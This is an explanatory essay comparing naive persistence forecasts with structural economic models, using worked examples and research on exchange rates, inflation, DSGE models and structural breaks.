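# Persistence forecasts and structural models during technological transitions

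## What are persistence forecasts and structural models, and how are they compared?

A persistence forecast carries forward the latest level of a quantity, its latest increment or its recent growth rate, without accounting for what makes the quantity change. A structural model derives its prediction from assumed causes, such as prices, policy, investment or research effort. Economists, energy analysts and people who forecast AI capabilities use both, and they often disagree about which to trust more.

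Structural models often forecast no better than persistence forecasts, even though they can draw on knowledge of causes as well as the quantity's history. Diebold (1997), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, recounts that large models of the whole economy flourished in the late 1950s and 1960s, until a series of studies in the early 1970s found that simple statistical extrapolations often forecast economic activity just as well.

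### Three ways to assume that nothing changes

Write Y for the latest value of a series and k for the number of periods ahead. The no-change forecast is then

forecast = Y

for every k. A driver who expects next week's petrol price to equal this week's is making one. It is the best forecast for a random walk, a series that moves each period by a random step, independent of earlier steps and zero on average. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, gives the dollar–euro rate as an example. Over 2,669 daily observations the average daily change was tiny beside the day-to-day scatter, and the forecast for each of the next 20 trading days was simply the last value, 1.418. (Exchange rates are the classic case of a no-change forecast competing with economic theory.) For seasonal data there is a variant, which the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* describes: the forecast for next January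 is last January's value.

The constant-increment forecast adds the same absolute amount d each period:

forecast = Y + k × d

Parents whose child grew six centimetres last year, and who buy a coat with room for six more, are using it. The constant-growth forecast keeps the percentage change g instead:

forecast = Y × (1 + g)^k

A savings account with a fixed interest rate and no withdrawals is an everyday example of constant percentage growth. This growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) apply a version of this constant-growth model to the costs of 53 technologies. The growth rate, g, is negative because the costs fall.

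All three have some claim to the phrase "assume nothing changes", and they can give wildly different answers. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 after growing 30% a year. A year ago it stood at about 77, so the latest increment is 23. Five years ahead, the forecasts and their errors are these:

| Baseline | Forecast | Error if growth stays at 30% (outcome 371) | Error if growth falls to 10% (outcome 161) |
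|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 100 | 271 too low | 61 too low |
| Constant-increment | 215 | 156 too low | 54 too high |
| Constant-growth | 371 | 0 | 210 too high |

If growth continues at the same rate, the constant-growth forecast is exactly right and the other two are far too low. If growth drops to 10%, the constant-growth forecast has by far the largest error. Constant growth comes closest when average growth over the five years stays above roughly 24%, the no-change forecast when it falls below about 9.5%, and the constant-increment forecast when it is in between. A claim that a model "beat the naive forecast" therefore means little unless the reader knows which naive forecast was used. This matters most for solar power, because its capacity grew exponentially. *Beyond 2050* (2025) notes that the International Energy Agency's scenarios consistently underestimated that growth.

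Choosing a baseline still leaves a choice of window. The obvious estimate of d is the average change over the history, and the changes in between cancel, leaving

d = (last value − first value) / (number of periods)

The result depends only on the two endpoints, and Nau warns that it is very sensitive to how much history is included. For the S&P 500 share index from 1950 to 2009, the same calculation on logarithms gives growth of about 0.56% a month, or 6.9% a year. A forecaster who had looked only at the 1950s would have extrapolated a boom, and one who had looked only at the 1970s would have extrapolated stagnation. A fitted trend line passes through the centre of the data and moves little when a new observation arrives, whereas a persistence forecast restarts from the last value every time.

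### Forecasting from causes

The simplest structural model is a weighted sum of inputs:

forecast = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …

Each X is a supposed cause, and each b measures how strongly the outcome responds to it. The textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* lists advertising plans, reservations, population change and the weather as possible inputs for a company's sales. Models of an economy or an energy system contain many such relations, and some replace the weighted sum with a search for the cheapest way to meet demand.

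Suppose a household's gas supplier charges $20 a month plus 10 cents per unit, and heating the house takes 60 units a month for each degree that it is colder outside than inside. In a month when the average difference is 15 degrees, the bill is 20 + 0.10 × 60 × 15 = $110. The formula can also be used to calculate the bill if the price of gas doubled, which no persistence forecast can do. Diebold calls this a conditional forecast, meaning one that depends on an assumption about, for example, what policymakers will do, and argues that it requires a structural model. Someone who only wants the likely path under unchanged policy does not need one.

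Many analysts fit an S-shaped curve to a technology's past growth and extend the curve to forecast its future. This method assumes a shape, with an eventual ceiling, but doesn't model causes, so it falls between structural models and the three baselines. It is best treated as another extrapolation. It can go wrong in more ways than a straight line, but it is more likely to predict a slowdown when growth is about to slow.

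### Hindcasts and the inputs problem

Researchers use hindcasts so they don't have to wait ten years to score a ten-year forecast. They give each method only the data available up to a past year, then compare its forecast with what happened. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues did this for onshore wind in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, using data up to 2015. An exponential curve, which is the constant-growth idea fitted to a longer history, projected that wind would supply 13% of the world's electricity in 2023. A logistic curve, the standard S-shape, projected 5%. The actual share was 7%.

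A careful test repeats the hindcast from many starting years, because the result from a single year is weak evidence. Hindcasts still tend to make the tested method look better than it is, because whoever designed the method usually knew roughly what had happened. They can also include figures that statistical agencies revised after the forecast date. Forecasts published at the time avoid both problems, and it is easy to calculate what a persistence baseline would have predicted on the same date.

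Another difficulty with structural models is where their inputs come from. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* distinguishes ex-ante from ex-post forecasts. An ex-ante forecast uses only information available when it is made, so its inputs must be forecast too. An ex-post forecast uses the values the inputs actually took.

In the heating bill example, suppose the last bill was $110 and the weather service expects a temperature gap of 20 degrees next month. The formula then predicts $140. The month turns out mild, with a gap of 16 degrees, and the bill is $116. The formula missed by $24 and the no-change forecast by $6, even though the formula describes the house perfectly and would have given $116 with the true temperature. The ex-ante result, based on the expected temperature, is what matters to a person who has to budget. The ex-post result, based on the true temperature,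 tests whether the modeller has the causes right. The two results can favour different forecasts, as they do here. If a structural model loses even with the true inputs, a wrong weather forecast cannot explain the loss.

### Scoring the contest

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. To compare methods across series measured in dollars, gigawatts or test scores, forecasters use the error ratio, which is a method's typical error divided by that of a persistence forecast over the same dates and horizon. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A ratio below 1 means the method's typical error was smaller than the persistence forecast's, and a ratio of 1.2 means it was a fifth larger. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* lists related measures, including Theil's U, the relative absolute error and the mean absolute scaled error.

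The choice of baseline matters as much here as before. Suppose a structural model forecast 180 for the quantity that stood at 100, and the outcome was 371. The model's error ratio is 0.71 against the no-change forecast and 1.23 against the constant-increment forecast, so it was more accurate than the first and less accurate than the second. Its ratio against the constant-growth forecast is undefined because that forecast was exactly right, which makes the denominator zero.

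*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) shows that division by zero occurs in ordinary data whenever two consecutive values are equal. Near-zero divisors are nearly as bad, because a few enormous ratios dominate the average. It is safer to average each method's errors first and divide once. Hyndman and Koehler propose the mean absolute scaled error, which divides by the average error of one-step no-change forecasts in the earlier data used for fitting.

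That remedy can mislead at long horizons. For a random walk, the typical error of a no-change forecast grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is twice as large four steps ahead as one step ahead. The no-change forecast would therefore score about 2 on Hyndman and Koehler's measure at four steps, and a rival scoring 1.5 would be clearly more accurate despite its score above 1.

Which error to average also needs care. Lunsford and West (2023), in *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, looked at series that fluctuate around a fixed mean, for which the no-change forecast is plainly the wrong model. They compared two measures. Bias is the plain average of the errors, so that misses above and below cancel. The root mean squared error squares each miss first, so nothing cancels. For one-step no-change forecasts, the errors are x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂ and so on,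 and when they are added up everything drops out except the ends:

bias = (last value − first value) / (number of forecasts)

The bias of a no-change forecast shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate, however bad each one is. In 1,000 simulated series, the no-change forecast had a smaller bias than the correct type of model in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the horizon and how the model was fitted, but it never had a smaller root mean squared error. Low bias alone is therefore weak evidence for a persistence forecast, and the error ratio should be based on the size of the errors.

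### Breaks and technological transitions

These scores are easiest to interpret when the future resembles the past. A break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series. A level shift changes the value that the series tends towards but leaves its other dynamics the same. A slope change raises or lowers the growth rate. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) treats the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in the level of American economic series, and the slowdown after the 1973 oil shock as a change in their slope.

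The difference affects which baseline forecasts well. For example, a series growing 10% a year might reach 110, then fall to 96.8 because a one-off loss takes a fifth off the expected 121, and then resume 10% growth. A constant-growth forecast based only on the latest year would extrapolate the 12% fall and predict 85 for the following year, when the outcome would be 106. If growth had instead slowed permanently to 5%, the latest year would have been a better guide than the long-run average. With only one unusual year of data, the forecaster cannot tell whether the change is a one-off loss or a lasting shift in growth.

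Clements and Hendry (2010) point out in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* that whether a break occurs depends on the model as well as on the world. Their "location shifts" include changes in both level and long-run growth. If the gas price doubles, anyone extrapolating past heating bills faces a break, while the formula that includes the price still works. If the owner insulates the loft, the 60 units per degree become 40 and the formula breaks too. A structural model can therefore help with a break that arrives through one of its inputs, but not with a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

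Both kinds of trouble are likely during technological transitions. *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (Geels, 2002) defines these as "major technological changes in the way societal functions are fulfilled", and includes changes in user habits, regulation, industrial networks, infrastructure and cultural meaning. A better light bulb in the same socket would hardly qualify, but the replacement of horses by cars clearly does because it also brought roads, fuel stations and traffic laws.

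The pattern of growth during a transition also changes without any sudden shock. Jakhmola and colleagues divide the spread of technologies that depend on policy into an erratic early phase, an accelerating phase, a long and nearly linear phase with occasional pulses, and a final slowdown. Constant percentage growth describes the accelerating phase tolerably well, although the percentage rate is already declining by then. Constant increments suit the nearly linear phase, and a forecast of no change suits the end. The best baseline may therefore change from one decade to the next, and forecasters cannot tell from the early data when it will.

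Comparing the methods therefore requires measuring their errors both on average and around a break, since neither result determines the other. Suppose a structural model misses by 11 in each of 19 ordinary years and by 20 in the year of a break, while a persistence forecast misses by 10 in each ordinary year and by 100 in the break year. The persistence forecast is more accurate in 19 of the 20 years, but the structural model has the smaller average error, with an error ratio of 0.79 over the whole period. Around the break, forecasts made before it need separate scores from forecasts made after it, because foreseeing a change and adapting to one that has already happened are different skills.

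## Does a no-change forecast beat economic models?

A no-change forecast usually matches or beats economic models at predicting exchange rates up to a year ahead. Over several years, some simple economic relations do better. For inflation, which approach is more accurate depends heavily on the decade. Exchange rates have by far the longest record of such comparisons, and the first one gave the models information no real forecaster could have had.

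### Meese and Rogoff's test

By the late 1970s economists had several theories of exchange rates that fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, asked whether the theories could also forecast. They used the dollar's rates against the German mark, the Japanese yen and the British pound, plus a trade-weighted average of its rates against ten currencies. Their three structural models are versions of one equation:

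s = a₀ + a₁M + a₂Y + a₃R + a₄P + a₅T + a₆T*

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency. M, Y, R and P are the gaps between the United States and the other country in money supply, income, short-term interest rates and expected inflation (M and Y in logarithms). T and T* are the two countries' accumulated trade balances. All three theories imply that a₁ equals 1, so if the American money supply grows 10% relative to Germany's, a mark should cost about 10% more in dollars, other things equal.

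The flexible-price model assumes that the prices of goods adjust immediately, and it leaves out P and the trade balances. The sticky-price model assumes they adjust slowly, so it adds P. The Hooper–Morton model includes every term.

The monthly data began in March 1973, at the start of the era of floating currencies. Meese and Rogoff estimated each model on the data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added December's data, re-estimated all the coefficients and made new forecasts, repeating this each month until the data ended in June 1981. The models needed future values of money, income and interest rates. The test was ex-post, meaning that Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual values, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

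In the main comparison, no structural model had a smaller root mean squared error than the no-change forecast at any horizon. Meese and Rogoff suspected that an unstable demand for money might be to blame, so they ran a variant with price levels in place of money supplies. The errors from that variant, in approximate percentages, are these:

| Exchange rate | No-change, 1 month | Three models, 1 month | No-change, 12 months | Three models, 12 months |
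|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 to 3.78 | 12.98 | 15.25 to 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 to 4.42 | 18.31 | 20.55 to 21.80 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 to 2.94 | 9.96 | 12.28 to 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 2.18 to 2.48 | 8.65 | 9.45 to 10.48 |

At twelve months, the alternatives' errors were 1.09 to 1.48 times as large as the no-change forecast's. The no-change forecast was still inaccurate, with a typical error of 18% for the yen.

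Those alternatives included purely statistical methods, such as a constant-growth forecast that extended each currency's average past change. It was slightly better than no change for the pound at six and twelve months, but much worse for the yen and the trade-weighted dollar. So the winner was one particular persistence forecast, no change, and a forecaster who extrapolated the trend would have lost too.

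In a few cases, a structural model beat the no-change forecast. With past inflation as a proxy for expected inflation, the Hooper–Morton model did so for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months, by about two percentage points. For the yen against the mark, the sticky-price model's twelve-month error was 16.0%, compared with 19.4% for the no-change forecast. Neither model beat the no-change forecast for most other currencies.

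The models could have had the right causes but badly estimated coefficients, since eight years of data is not much for an equation with seven coefficients. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), the same two economists therefore took the coefficients from theory and earlier research. They tried 150 combinations for the flexible-price model, 330 for the sticky-price model and 660 for Hooper–Morton. None beat the no-change forecast at a horizon under twelve months.

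Beyond a year, some combinations did beat the no-change forecast, and at three years the best ones had errors 30% to 50% smaller. But Meese and Rogoff could identify those combinations only after seeing the outcomes, and the best ones changed with the horizon. They called the result essentially in-sample, meaning that they had used the same data to choose the model and to judge it. They considered several explanations for the failure at short horizons, including unstable coefficients and poorly measured expectations, but did not settle on one.

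### More models, more currencies

Two decades later, *Empirical exchange rate models of the nineties* (Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual, 2005) repeated the exercise with five models, five dollar exchange rates, two test periods, and horizons of one quarter, one year and five years. Some versions used the actual future values of their inputs, as in 1983. Others used only what a forecaster would have known at the time, and predicted that the exchange rate would move part of the way toward the value the model implied.

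Of 216 comparisons between a model and the no-change forecast, 151 showed no statistically significant difference in squared error. The no-change forecast was significantly better in 63, and the model was significantly better in 2. The 151 results do not show that theory failed, but a model that needs data on money, prices and productivity should be more accurate than a forecast that needs only one number.

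Purchasing power parity, the oldest model in the set, holds that exchange rates offset differences in inflation. If American prices rise 10% more than Japanese prices, the dollar should lose about 10% against the yen. Cheung and colleagues used the parity rate itself as the forecast. These forecasts were very poor one quarter ahead, with an error ratio of almost 6 for the Canadian dollar, because currencies can stay far from parity for years. Five years ahead, the ratio for the mark after 1983 was 0.64, but the difference was not statistically significant, and eighteen years of data contain only three or four separate five-year periods.

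In a later study, *Exchange rate prediction redux*, Cheung, Chinn, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2019) extended the data to 2014, added the euro and tested eight models. At short horizons, no model consistently beat the no-change forecast. At horizons of one and five years, a version of purchasing power parity that allows a gradual return to parity beat it in 21 of 26 cases. This is probably the best evidence that a structural relation can outperform a no-change forecast of exchange rates, and purchasing power parity is one of the simplest relations in economic theory.

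Models also do better when the question is whether a currency will rise or fall. A no-change forecast doesn't predict a direction, so the benchmark is a coin toss. In the 2005 study, models predicted the direction significantly better than a coin toss in 50 of the 216 cases and significantly worse in 23. Chance alone would produce about 22 significant results in total. Of the 50 successes, 22 came at the five-year horizon and only 10 at one quarter. In *Exchange rate prediction redux*, the models beat the coin toss in 29% of cases. The most successful model there combined prices, productivity, debt and other inputs and beat the coin toss in 23 of 33 cases, but it was given the actual future values of its inputs.

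A model can usually get the direction right and still make large errors. It might correctly predict nine small rises, forecasting 1% each time, and then miss a 20% fall. An importer deciding only whether to buy currency today or next month might still find the model useful, provided the fall didn't come at a bad moment.

### Disputed victories

During the 2000s, several studies reported that economic models had begun to beat no-change forecasts at short horizons as well. Engel, Mark and West (2007), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, found that forecasts improved when economists pooled data from many countries and looked further ahead. They also argued for judging the models in other ways, such as by how currencies respond to economic news.

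Rogoff and Stavrakeva (2008), in *The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting*, re-examined three of the leading positive results and thought the enthusiasm exaggerated. Part of their objection is that the Clark–West test, a popular statistical method, tests whether the exchange rate is a random walk, not whether the model's forecasts have smaller errors.

Suppose an interest-rate gap pushes a currency up by 1%, but the model predicts 3%. The currency is then not a random walk, and with enough data the test will detect this. But ignoring the noise that affects both forecasts, the model misses by two percentage points and the no-change forecast by only one. A mixture of one part model and two parts no change would be exactly right, so the model contains useful information, but it is hard to find the right mixture in advance. Meese and Rogoff had already tried combining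 forecasts in pairs, and no pair that beat the no-change forecast for one exchange rate did so for another.

The wins also appeared or disappeared depending on which years were chosen. I think this part of the objection is harder to answer than the other, because it doesn't rely on a subtle statistical point.

None of the models Rogoff and Stavrakeva reviewed consistently beat the no-change forecast across test periods. Their own pooled model did somewhat better, but its advantage also varied with the period. Much of that advantage came from a statistical adjustment for shocks common to all countries rather than from the economics.

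In *Exchange Rate Predictability*, Rossi (2013) surveyed the field, ran new tests and found that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, horizon, period, model and evaluation method. Linear models with few coefficients did best. The promising predictors were countries' net foreign assets and the Taylor rule, a formula linking a central bank's interest rate to inflation and economic slack. Purchasing power parity and the monetary models typically had no success at horizons under two or three years. Where predictability appeared, it was usually limited to some countries and short periods, which makes it hard to choose a model in advance.

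Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published ratios of a model's forecast error to the no-change forecast's error. The average ratio was 1.04, so the models' errors were typically about 4% larger. Other things equal, using purchasing power parity lowered the ratio by about 7%, each extra year of forecast horizon lowered it by about 2%, and nonlinear methods raised it by about 5%. Studies in the most prestigious journals reported better forecasts, which Jackson and Magkonis read as a sign of publication bias, so the true average may be higher than 1.04.

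### Have exchange rate models improved?

Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, argue that exchange rate models used to fail but now work. Their equation uses real interest rates, inflation, the American trade balance and measures of global financial risk and demand for safe, liquid assets. It accounts for 24% to 38% of the variation in monthly exchange rate changes for seven currencies between 1999 and 2023. A version without the liquidity measure accounts for only 5% to 14% between 1973 and 1998. The equation does poorly for the yen and the Swiss franc throughout.

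They also ran a 1983-style test, estimating the equation on the previous 20 years of data and moving forward a month at a time. The equation rarely beat the no-change forecast early on, but by August 2023 it beat that forecast for all seven currencies, according to the Clark–West test. They attribute the change to central banks adopting inflation targets.

This is good evidence that the inputs now matter to exchange rates, but weaker evidence about forecasting, because the equation explains each month's change using interest rates and risk measures from the same month, and because the result depends on the test that Rogoff and Stavrakeva had criticised. The relations can also fail again. Hassan and colleagues (2025) note that after the American tariff announcement of 2 April 2025, the dollar fell sharply while global financial stress rose, although the dollar normally strengthens when stress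 rises. A forecaster who had predicted the stress perfectly and relied on the usual pattern would have got the dollar's direction wrong.

More flexible methods have not changed the short-horizon result. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), four machine-learning methods failed to beat the no-change forecast for the Canadian dollar. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) reports that the no-change forecast accounts for more of the variation in the same currency's level at every horizon than the paper's models, which account for 84% to 92%. These percentages are high because the exchange rate moves little from hour to hour.

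### Inflation

The usual alternative to a no-change forecast of inflation is one based on the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is unusually low. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) tested American forecasts from a textbook Phillips curve, from more elaborate versions, and from the Federal Reserve's staff against the assumption that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. Over the preceding fifteen years, none of the three was more accurate than the no-change forecast, and none predicted whether inflation would rise or fall any better than a coin toss.

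Stock and Watson replied that the result was real but specific to the period studied. In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007), they showed that Phillips curves had done better before the mid-1980s, when inflation swung widely. Inflation was calmer afterwards, so forecast errors shrank, but there was less movement for a model to explain, which made a simple baseline harder to beat.

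Stock and Watson offered a better baseline than the no-change forecast, which splits inflation into a slowly moving trend and temporary noise. If the trend has been moving a lot, the forecast follows the latest figures closely. If most recent movement looks like noise, it averages over a longer period. *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (2008) found that the Phillips curve beat such baselines only in some periods, which tended to be when unemployment was far from its normal level. This is more useful than an average over all years, because a forecaster can see roughly how unusual unemployment is at the time.

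The inflation surge of 2021–2023 was a harsh test for both approaches. Each December, Federal Reserve policymakers publish projections for the following year, based on both models and judgement. Their median projections for inflation in consumer spending prices were 1.8% for 2021, 2.6% for 2022 and 3.1% for 2023. Actual inflation was between 5% and 6% in both 2021 and 2022, and a little under 3% in 2023.

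A no-change forecast would have done even worse than the policymakers for 2021, because inflation in 2020 was only slightly above 1%. For 2022 it would have been nearly right because inflation stayed high, while the policymakers expected a return towards the 2% target and missed by about three points. They expected the same for 2023 and were close, while the no-change forecast would have been about three points too high. Over the three years, the average misses are roughly equal, at around two and a half points. Three forecasts can't settle much, and the policymakers' forecasts test models only indirectly because they include judgement.

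### Large theoretical models and very long horizons

Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models are the most ambitious structural models in macroeconomics. They derive the behaviour of a whole economy from households and firms that plan ahead, a central bank that follows a rule, and random shocks. Smets and Wouters (2007), in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*, showed that such a model could compete in forecasting with Bayesian vector autoregressions, statistical models that predict each variable from the recent past of all of them. Central banks took this as a reason to use DSGE models, which also describe the effects of policy.

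A model can match its competitors and still forecast poorly. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, found that a standard DSGE model forecast American inflation and growth very badly in absolute terms during the calm decades before the financial crisis. Statistical models and the Federal Reserve's staff did equally badly.

Forecasting accuracy in a calm period is a poor way to tell good theories from bad ones. If a central bank successfully offsets every foreseeable movement in inflation, only unforeseeable movements remain, and a correct model would forecast no better than a naive one. The DSGE model itself implies something close to this, but a wrong model could imply it too. For exchange rates, DSGE models and vector autoregressions did slightly worse than simple linear equations: their error ratios were about 6% higher in the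 collection by Jackson and Magkonis, which groups the two types of model together.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns horizons of five years or less. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested six statistical models at 10, 25 and 50 years, using long annual records of ten economic variables from many countries. The test was whether each model was well calibrated, meaning its forecast ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should. For variables that don't return to a fixed average, a random walk was reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. For variables that do, a model with gradual reversion worked at the same horizons. No model was well calibrated at 50 years.

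A forecast can be well calibrated but very imprecise. A random walk's errors grow with the square root of time, so a range that is 4 points wide after one year is 20 points wide after 25. Lunsford and West tested no structural models, so their results support using a no-change forecast with well-calibrated ranges for some variables, but don't show that it beats structural models over decades.

### From currencies to technology

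The breaks in these records came mostly from changes in policy and finance or from a pandemic, such as the floating of currencies in 1973, the adoption of inflation targets, and the inflation surge of 2021. New technology played little part. The main exception in American data is the acceleration of productivity in the 1990s, which also raises the question of how soon anyone could have noticed it. Exchange rates and inflation also lack the sustained growth of a spreading technology. While that growth lasts, the no-change forecast is the weakest of the three baselines for the technology.

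## Why does a forecast with no theory beat one with a theory?

A no-change forecast can beat a structural model even when the model represents the causes correctly. This often happens because the model assumes a series will return to an estimated level, and that level has since moved. Errors in estimating the model's coefficients and forecasting its inputs can also make its forecasts less accurate. In addition, some correct theories imply that what they explain is almost unpredictable.

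### When the equilibrium moves

Most economic models contain an equilibrium, meaning a level, or a relation between variables, to which the economy returns after a disturbance. Unemployment might drift back to 5%, or wages to a stable relation with prices. Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, counts almost all regression equations in this class, along with DSGE models. In its simplest form, the equation is

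change = a × (equilibrium − last value) + shock

where a is the fraction of the gap that closes each period.

Suppose a is 0.5 and the series has settled at its equilibrium of 10. Something unforeseen then moves the equilibrium to 20, and there are no other shocks. Each period, two forecasters predict the next value. One uses the old model, which still has an equilibrium of 10, and the other predicts that the next value will equal the current one.

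| Period after the shift | Outcome | Old model's forecast | Error | No-change forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 13.75 | 5 | 17.5 | 1.25 |

The old model is 5 too low every time. It also gets the direction wrong: from 15 it forecasts a fall to 12.5, and the series rises to 17.5. A little algebra shows why new data don't help. Subtracting each forecast from the outcome gives

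old model's error = a × (new equilibrium − old equilibrium) + shock

no-change error = a × (new equilibrium − last value) + shock

The first line no longer contains the last value, so that error stays the same however far the series has moved. The second error shrinks as the series approaches its new equilibrium. Economists used to call these models "error-correction" models. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) dropped that name because, after a shift, the models correct towards the wrong equilibrium.

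Clements and Hendry later derived the same result for systems of many variables. For a growing series, their simple alternative is a constant-increment forecast, which repeats the last change instead of the last level. It works because the latest change already reflects whatever happened, including causes that no economist has identified. They concede that such a forecast "closely tracks outcomes after the event" but doesn't foresee them. In the example, both forecasters miss by 5 in the first period.

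In Hendry's illustration from British demand for money, people close a tenth of the gap to equilibrium each period, the equilibrium moves by about 50%, and a typical random shock is 1.5%. The model's next-period forecasts then miss by about 5% every time. One period after the shift, repeating the last growth rate gives an average miss of only about 0.5%. The model's long-range errors build up towards 50% of the money stock. Re-estimating the model as data arrive would eventually drive the estimate of a, the share of the gap closed each period, to zero, leaving a model with no equilibrium.

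The old model in the table was exactly right until the shift. *Forecasting with structural change* (Yoon, 1998) shows that when there is structural change, a no-change forecast can have a smaller mean squared error than even the true model. A forecaster who knows how the economy used to work may therefore do no better than one who knows only the latest figure.

Other breaks do less damage. Suppose the equilibrium stays at 10 but the series starts closing only a quarter of its gap each period, and the random shocks have a variance of 1. The old model's errors still average zero, and its mean squared error rises from 1 to only 1.14. Rossi (2019) warns in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that a break in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. A policymaker who relied on the old speed of adjustment could still make a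 serious mistake.

### How much accuracy the right equilibrium is worth

Ignoring the equilibrium makes a forecast less accurate when there is no structural break. With shocks of variance 1, the correct model has a mean squared error of 1, since it misses only the shocks. The no-change forecast also misses the pull back towards equilibrium, which raises its mean squared error to 1.33. The correct model's root mean squared error is therefore only 13% smaller.

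That is a thin margin to set against the risk of a shift. Once the series has settled around a new equilibrium, the mean squared error of the unrevised model is

1 + (0.5 × shift)²

The model's mean squared error exceeds 1.33 when the shift is larger than about 1.15 standard deviations of the shock. Such a shift would be hard to see on a chart because the series ordinarily strays that far from its equilibrium. The shift of 10 in the table gives a mean squared error of 26. At that size, forecasting with the outdated equilibrium for one period cancels the advantage the model gained over 74 quiet periods.

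The correct model's advantage over a persistence forecast is even smaller when the series adjusts slowly. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, notes that half of any departure from purchasing power parity typically disappears in two to four years. If an exchange rate halved its distance from a known, fixed equilibrium every three years, the correct model would reduce the typical forecast error by about 0.5% one month ahead, 5% one year ahead and 19% five years ahead. This idealised calculation matches the exchange rate record, in which parity was of little use at short horizons but did better over several years.

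### Estimation, missing causes and inputs

A real forecaster has to estimate a structural model's coefficients, while the no-change forecast has none to estimate. As a rough rule, estimating k coefficients from n observations raises the mean squared error by a fraction k/n. The largest equation in Meese and Rogoff's exchange rate test had seven coefficients, and its first forecasts used 45 months of data, so estimation alone would have added about 16% to the mean squared error. At a horizon of one month, that increase is far larger than the reduction from using the correct equilibrium in the calculation above.

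Leaving out a real cause can therefore improve a forecast. Under the rule, a forecaster with 45 observations should omit any cause that contributes less than about a forty-fifth as much variance as the shocks do. The same reasoning favours autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* attributes much of their success to their small number of coefficients.

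Omitting an important cause can hurt a structural model more than a persistence forecast. A café owner might predict weekly sales from prices and the season without knowing that a building site has opened nearby. Last week's sales already include the builders' lunches, so repeating last week's figure will capture them if the builders are still there next week. Hendry shows that this can happen even without a structural break. In his numerical example, repeating the latest change beats an otherwise correct model if the missing influence keeps more than about three quarters of its strength from one period to the next.

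A model with a theory has a further handicap because its inputs must also be forecast. In the heating bill example, the formula beats the no-change forecast only if the weather service beats a no-change forecast of the weather. Even a very good account of the house doesn't improve the weather forecast. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* makes the more general point that there are many steps between being able to predict a variable at one moment and being able to forecast it over a future period from a model of past data.

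### Behaviour that responds to policy

The heating formula also predicts that doubling the price of gas would raise a $110 bill to $200. But the household might respond by turning the thermostat down two degrees, which would bring the bill to $176. The formula describes the household's habits at the old price, and the new price would have changed them.

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) made this argument about models of whole economies. The models' equations summarise decisions by people who take government policy into account, so a change of policy changes the equations. For example, a government might see that unemployment has been low when inflation was high, and decide to accept permanently higher inflation to keep unemployment low. Once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the old relation no longer holds. Economists call this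 the Lucas critique.

Lucas thought his critique had "only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, so it is not a general explanation for failed forecasts. He argued that it was fundamental for comparing policies, because a model can forecast well for years under one policy and still be wrong about the effects of another. Good forecasts under an unchanged policy are therefore weak evidence that a model will correctly predict the effects of a new one.

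In financial markets, forecasting methods can fail because people use them. Rossi's review of instabilities cites research in which some trading rules stopped working soon after publication. If a rule reliably identifies a cheap share, investors who know the rule buy the share until it is no longer cheap. The rule may have been sound when first tested.

### Theories that imply a near-random walk

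A related argument concerns theories that are correct and remain so. The price of a currency depends partly on what people expect later, so many theories treat the exchange rate as a weighted average of present and expected future fundamentals, such as relative money supplies and incomes:

exchange rate = (1 − b) × (f₀ + b × f₁ + b² × f₂ + …)

Here f₀ is the current fundamental, f₁ is its expected value one period ahead, and so on. The discount factor b lies between 0 and 1. The current period gets half the total weight if b is 0.5, but only 1% if b is 0.99.

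Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, prove that such an exchange rate approaches a random walk as b approaches 1, if some shocks to fundamentals are permanent. Nearly all the weight then falls on the distant future, so a temporary movement in money or income barely affects the average. News of a permanent change affects it a great deal, but the exchange rate responds as soon as the news arrives, so little of the response is left to forecast when the fundamental later moves as expected.

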